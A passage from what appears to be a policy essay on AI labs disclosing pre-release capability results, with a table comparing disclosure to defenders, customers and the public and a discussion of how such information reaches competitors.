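| Defenders | Details of dangerous abilities before release | Safer software, but no forecast | An advantage for the chosen firms |
| All customers | Release windows and results by task | Direct help, at the same time as its competitors | Rival labs can be customers too |
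| The public | Expected scores with ranges, and the gap between internal and public models | Direct help, at the same time as its competitors | Rivals learn of a lead, and share prices may move |

Telling all customers is nearly the same as telling the public. Anyone can open an account, including a competitor, and information shared with thousands of firms won't stay secret for long. A lab that wants to keep its detailed results from rivals can share them only with a government, a few defenders or a testing body that releases only pass rates. Even pass rates reveal something, because a rival lab could submit its own test set. The testing body would have to limit who could use it and how often, and would then face the same question about favoured customers that the White House has not publicly answered.
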